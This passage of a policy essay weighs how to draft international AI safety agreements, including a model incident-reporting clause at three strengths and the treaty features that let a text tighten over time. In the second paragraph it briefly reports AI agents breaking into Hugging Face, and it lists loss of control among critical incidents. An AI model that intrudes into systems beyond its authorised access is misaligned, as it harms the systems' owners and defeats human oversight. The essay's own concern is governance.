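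A short deadline hurts the narrow deal too. Drafting can be quick, as the 1963 test ban took less than two weeks to negotiate, but two governments that are unwilling today would have to change their minds first. If the danger arrives in 2028 and the narrow deal's chance is 1%, it is worth 0.7, slightly less than the broad text. Neither strategy does much good in that case, and advocates might do better to work on technical safeguards or on the companies directly.

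Faster progress can also shorten the delay, because it makes alarming incidents more likely. The Antarctic ozone hole gave negotiators a similar shock. Within three months of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, six companies signed the White House accord and the American and Chinese governments announced an incident channel. Neither measure required much, which suggests that a shock speeds up whatever politicians are already willing to do. Campaigners will benefit more from a shock if they already have a strict draft ready.

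How Washington and Beijing should proceed depends partly on the pace of progress. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two governments exchange information regularly and take up red lines only after building confidence. Their progress so far has been slow. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security, and the unwritten understanding on military AI took two more years. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that the two countries could make without first building trust. That would save time if they could agree on the brakes, which they have avoided so far.

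### One clause at three strengths

Incident reporting is a useful subject for a first clause because governments already say they want it, and companies lose less by reporting an accident than by stopping work. But by mid-November the emergency mechanism that American and Chinese officials had discussed in September was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two governments may also have little incident information to exchange. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* [How the two superpowers will tame artificial intelligence] notes that no US federal law obliges developers to report safety incidents and that the White House accord sets no reporting deadlines.

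Material for a more exact clause already exists. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists events that a shared definition of a critical incident could include, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a harmful autonomous cyberattack and a significant loss of control. It suggests a deadline of about 72 hours, as in New York's law, and notes that South Korean, Chinese and draft American rules refer to a similar amount of training computation, around 10²⁶ operations. The clauses below are invented but use these elements.

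| Strength | Wording |
|---|---|
| Weak | "Participants recognise the importance of sharing information about serious AI incidents, as appropriate." |
| Modest, but easy to tighten | "Each participant will require its developers to report critical incidents to it within 72 hours, and will inform the other participants within a further 72 hours. A critical incident is the theft of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a harmful cyberattack that such a model carries out without instruction, or its developer's loss of control over it. On 1 March each year the UN scientific panel on AI will publish a list of known incidents and state which of them participants reported. Participants will revise the definition and the threshold every June." |
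| Strong | The modest clause, followed by: "The participant will order the developer to stop training and using the model until inspectors appointed by the other participants confirm that the developer has removed the cause." |

Under the weak clause, the US government could have said nothing about the Hugging Face attack and still kept its promise. Under the modest clause, OpenAI would have had three days to tell the government, which would have had three more to tell the other governments. If a draft asked governments to pass on only the incidents they knew about, a government could avoid its duty by not asking developers. Requiring developers to report closes that gap. It also makes the clause deeper, since the United States would have to pass a federal law.

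The strong clause would change behaviour most, but the two leading governments would probably refuse it because it lets foreign inspectors decide when an American or Chinese company may resume work. Such inspection may be technically possible. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

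The modest clause is still open to abuse. A developer may dispute what counts as losing control, and a model trained with fewer operations can be dangerous too. But the participants would have a date for discussing both problems and a published list of cases to consider.

### What each feature costs in signatures

The modest clause has four features that make a text easier to tighten, and drafters could add optional annexes as a fifth. The drawbacks listed in the table are judgements, based where possible on Bernauer and colleagues' data on environmental treaties.

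| Feature | What it makes possible | Likely cost in signatures |
|---|---|---|
| A defined breach | Outsiders can tell when a signatory has failed | Probably the highest, since numerical targets seem to put states off |
| A reporting date | Critics know when to expect an answer | Low, except among governments without the staff to prepare a report |
| A named reviewer | Somebody is responsible for noticing failures | Low in the environmental data, but higher if the reviewer needs access to secrets |
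| A scheduled revision | Members can tighten the text without starting again | Low if revision needs consensus, higher if a vote can bind those who lose it |
| Optional stricter annexes | Willing members can go further at once | Close to none |

Advocates can reduce some of these drawbacks. Treaties with their own secretariats attracted fewer ratifications, so it may be better to have an existing body do the reviews than to create a new one. Losing signatures over an exact definition is acceptable if the governments that drop out host no frontier developers.

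The features depend on one another. At Seoul, ministers set a date for proposals on risk thresholds but assigned nobody to report whether the proposals appeared, so no government had to explain why the Paris summit passed without them.

An AI safety text needs more frequent revision dates than the ozone treaties had. If AI capabilities double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual meetings and about four thousandfold in the four years that Montreal allowed between reviews. Governments could borrow Montreal's automatic cut so that they don't have to agree on each new limit. For example, the reporting threshold could fall by half each year unless two thirds of the members voted to keep it. They should be more careful about copying Montreal's adjustment rule, because if the votes for a change had to represent half of the world's AI computing power, the United States could probably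 block any change alone.

Optional annexes let each government decide when it is ready to join. When European states adopted their human rights convention in 1950, they did not have to accept its court's authority or let individuals bring complaints. Bodansky and Diringer recount that the court took eight years to set up, another two to decide its first case and eight more to find its first violation. By 1970 it had issued nine judgments. Today every member accepts both provisions and the court issues more than 1,500 decisions a year. Like entrapment, this worked well but slowly, so an annex on pausing dangerous training might have no members in the years when it mattered most.

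Drafters can also make a concession to one important government without weakening the text for everyone. In Montreal they let a country add the output of factories already under construction to its 1986 baseline, which suited the Soviet Union. The exception covered only factories contracted for before the signing and finished by the end of 1990, and it came with a cap on the country's consumption per person. An AI treaty could make a similar exception for data centres under construction. The Montreal baseline was also set at the year before the signing, so nobody could raise production during the talks to get a larger allowance.

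### When advocates should refuse to endorse a text

Endorsing a text takes an organisation little time, so the main reason to refuse is that the text would make a stronger deal less likely. The inequality above gives a rough test. The broad text does more harm than good if it would halve the chance of a stronger deal and has less than about a 2% chance of leading to one itself. Advocates can't measure either figure, but they can look for certain signs.

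The clearest sign that advocates should withhold support from a weak text is a stronger measure that it could displace. Bills on incident reporting and on oversight of advanced models have stalled in the US Congress, according to Delo. If Congress took one of them up again and companies cited the White House accord as a reason to vote against it, campaigners should not praise the accord while the bill is under consideration. They have much less reason to withhold support from the Finnish and Norwegian call of September, since no stricter international agreement was close to passing when it appeared.

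Advocates should also refuse to support a text that discourages signatories from going further, for example by describing voluntary measures as the right approach for the whole industry or by committing governments not to pass stricter national laws. They can ask for a sentence like the one at the end of the Montreal Protocol's control measures, which allows any member to take stricter steps than the protocol requires.

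A text can also be weaker than what its signatories have already said. An organisation that endorsed the New Delhi declaration as a statement about AI safety would have made it harder to hold 26 of the signatory governments to the warning they had given at Bletchley. It could reasonably have endorsed the parts on access for developing countries and said publicly that the declaration did not deal with catastrophic risk.

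Finally, advocates should refuse a text that has none of the five features if its organisers won't even call it a first step.

A refusal works best before the negotiators have finished, while the text can still change. An organisation can tell them that it will support the text if they keep a certain definition or review date, and will explain its absence if they don't. This threat is weak if officials don't need the organisation's approval, so a qualified welcome is often the better choice for smaller groups. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, took that approach for the Future of Life Institute in September, after world leaders spoke at the United Nations about the race to superintelligence. He welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination and added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.
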